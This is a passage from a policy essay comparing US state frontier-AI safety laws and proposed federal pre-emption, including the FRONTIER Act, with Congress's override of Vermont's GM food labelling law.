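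Enforcement is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. USDA, by contrast, could stop a company from planting its GM maize until the agency had seen the application. Illinois's auditors should help to discover violations there from 2028.

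### Washington's attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that part by 99 votes to 1. Later that year Republicans tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill but gave up, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports.

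President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws. It also denied part of a federal broadband fund to any state whose AI rules were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law like Colorado's.

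EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither a president nor the commission can cancel a state law on its own authority. Pre-emption normally has to come from the constitution, a statute or an agency to which Congress has given the power, so the group has a strong case. But legal threats can still lead states to weaken their laws. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the best-known state law on present harms, was meant to make companies guard against discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original.

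Congress took up the subject again in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would impose duties on frontier developers and limit state laws about AI development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* noted that the draft was narrower than the 2025 moratorium but revived the same dispute. One safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

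In July the two representatives turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan shows that the bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws, and that its definition of catastrophic risk has almost the same numbers and ways a catastrophe could occur. The bill also adds tiers based on spending.

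| Tier | Test, counted over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond the compute threshold | Report on each released model; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Safety framework and annual audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

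The outside body would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much as the EPA weighs benefits against risks when it registers the insecticide in Bt maize. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. No state law grants this power. The Institute for Law & AI had complained that the government, caught by surprise, had improvised a heavy-handed response to one AI company under powers not designed for frontier AI. A procedure with written reasons and a right of appeal would at least be more orderly.

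In return, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still regulate employers who use hiring software, protect children and set conditions on their own purchases. Because the three laws apply specifically to developers and catastrophic risk, Congress can define them precisely and pre-empt them without affecting much other state law.

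### How much of state law came from fear of catastrophe?

These laws are the clearest case in the AI record of a framing leading to a statute. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety helped sponsor SB 1047 a year after the group's statement on extinction. When SB 53 passed the legislature, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted that California was about to become the first state to regulate catastrophic risk. The California Legislature lists two AI safety advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, among the bill's sources. Oldenburg and Papyshev could not say how ideas about the future of AI reached policymakers, but in California they did so at least partly through campaigners who took a bill to a legislator.

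The trigger for each state's law also matches the risk that concerned its legislators. Colorado's legislators worried about discrimination and regulated uses of AI, while California's worried about catastrophe and regulated the developers of the largest models. Both states are under the same federal constitution, so the difference between American and European institutions cannot explain the contrast.

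Copying may better explain the number itself. SB 53 kept the figure from Biden's order, which Trump had already revoked. New York and Illinois then adopted it along with much of California's text, so the three laws are closer to one choice than to three independent tests of the framing. Fear of catastrophe also explains little about how strict the laws are. SB 1047 and SB 53 responded to the same fear, but the first could have kept a model off the market, while the second mostly requires documents. SB 53 came after the industry opposed SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it.

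SB 53 opens with findings that praise California's leadership in AI and the technology's future benefits, and it provides for planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute, so it is not purely a response to catastrophe either. Party politics also mattered. The first three states to pass these laws all had Democratic governors and legislatures, although people in Republican states worry about AI too.

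### Is Congress repeating what it did to Vermont?

With both GM food labels and AI, a few states legislated first, companies faced the prospect of rules that differed by state, and members of Congress from both parties proposed a single standard to replace the state laws. The federal labelling law came four weeks after Vermont's took effect, but by December 2026 California's AI law had been in force for eleven months and no federal statute had replaced it.

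The states with AI laws have more economic weight than Vermont had when it required labels on GM food. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois together account for about 40% of the American AI market, and describes their laws as a state-driven national standard. The laws are also similar enough that a company can write one safety framework for all of them, which weakens the complaint that state laws create a patchwork of rules. Food companies had to change millions of packets to comply with Vermont's law, but large AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks before California's SB 53 required it.

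State legislators also planned for a federal law. California can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The Illinois Senate's version was similar but required the federal rule to include independent audits. Vermont's GM labelling law, which Congress overrode, had no such provision.

The federal replacements for state law also differ. The 2016 law let companies replace Vermont's plain wording with a QR code and provided only weak enforcement. The FRONTIER Act would be stricter than the state laws for the largest companies, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but looser for some smaller ones. For example, a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would not have to publish a safety framework under the bill, although SB 53 requires one. The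 responsible official could also raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which would be a problem if developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute.

The gap of more than five years between the pre-emption of Vermont's labelling law and the start of mandatory federal labelling is the part of the GM precedent most worth avoiding. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write several of its main rules, but USDA also had a deadline for its labelling rules and missed it. If pre-emption began on the day the president signed the act, but the federal duties did not apply until the rules were written, there could again be a period in which developers had neither state nor federal duties.

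The November elections have made a simple repeat of the GM labelling precedent less likely. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive, possibly alongside a federal standard. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only those state laws that are less protective.

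A federal floor would have saved Vermont's label, since a shopper learns more from words on a packet than from a code she has to scan, but it would be harder to apply to AI. A 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but a court might struggle to decide whether Illinois's annual audit protects people more than continuous assessment by a federally licensed body.
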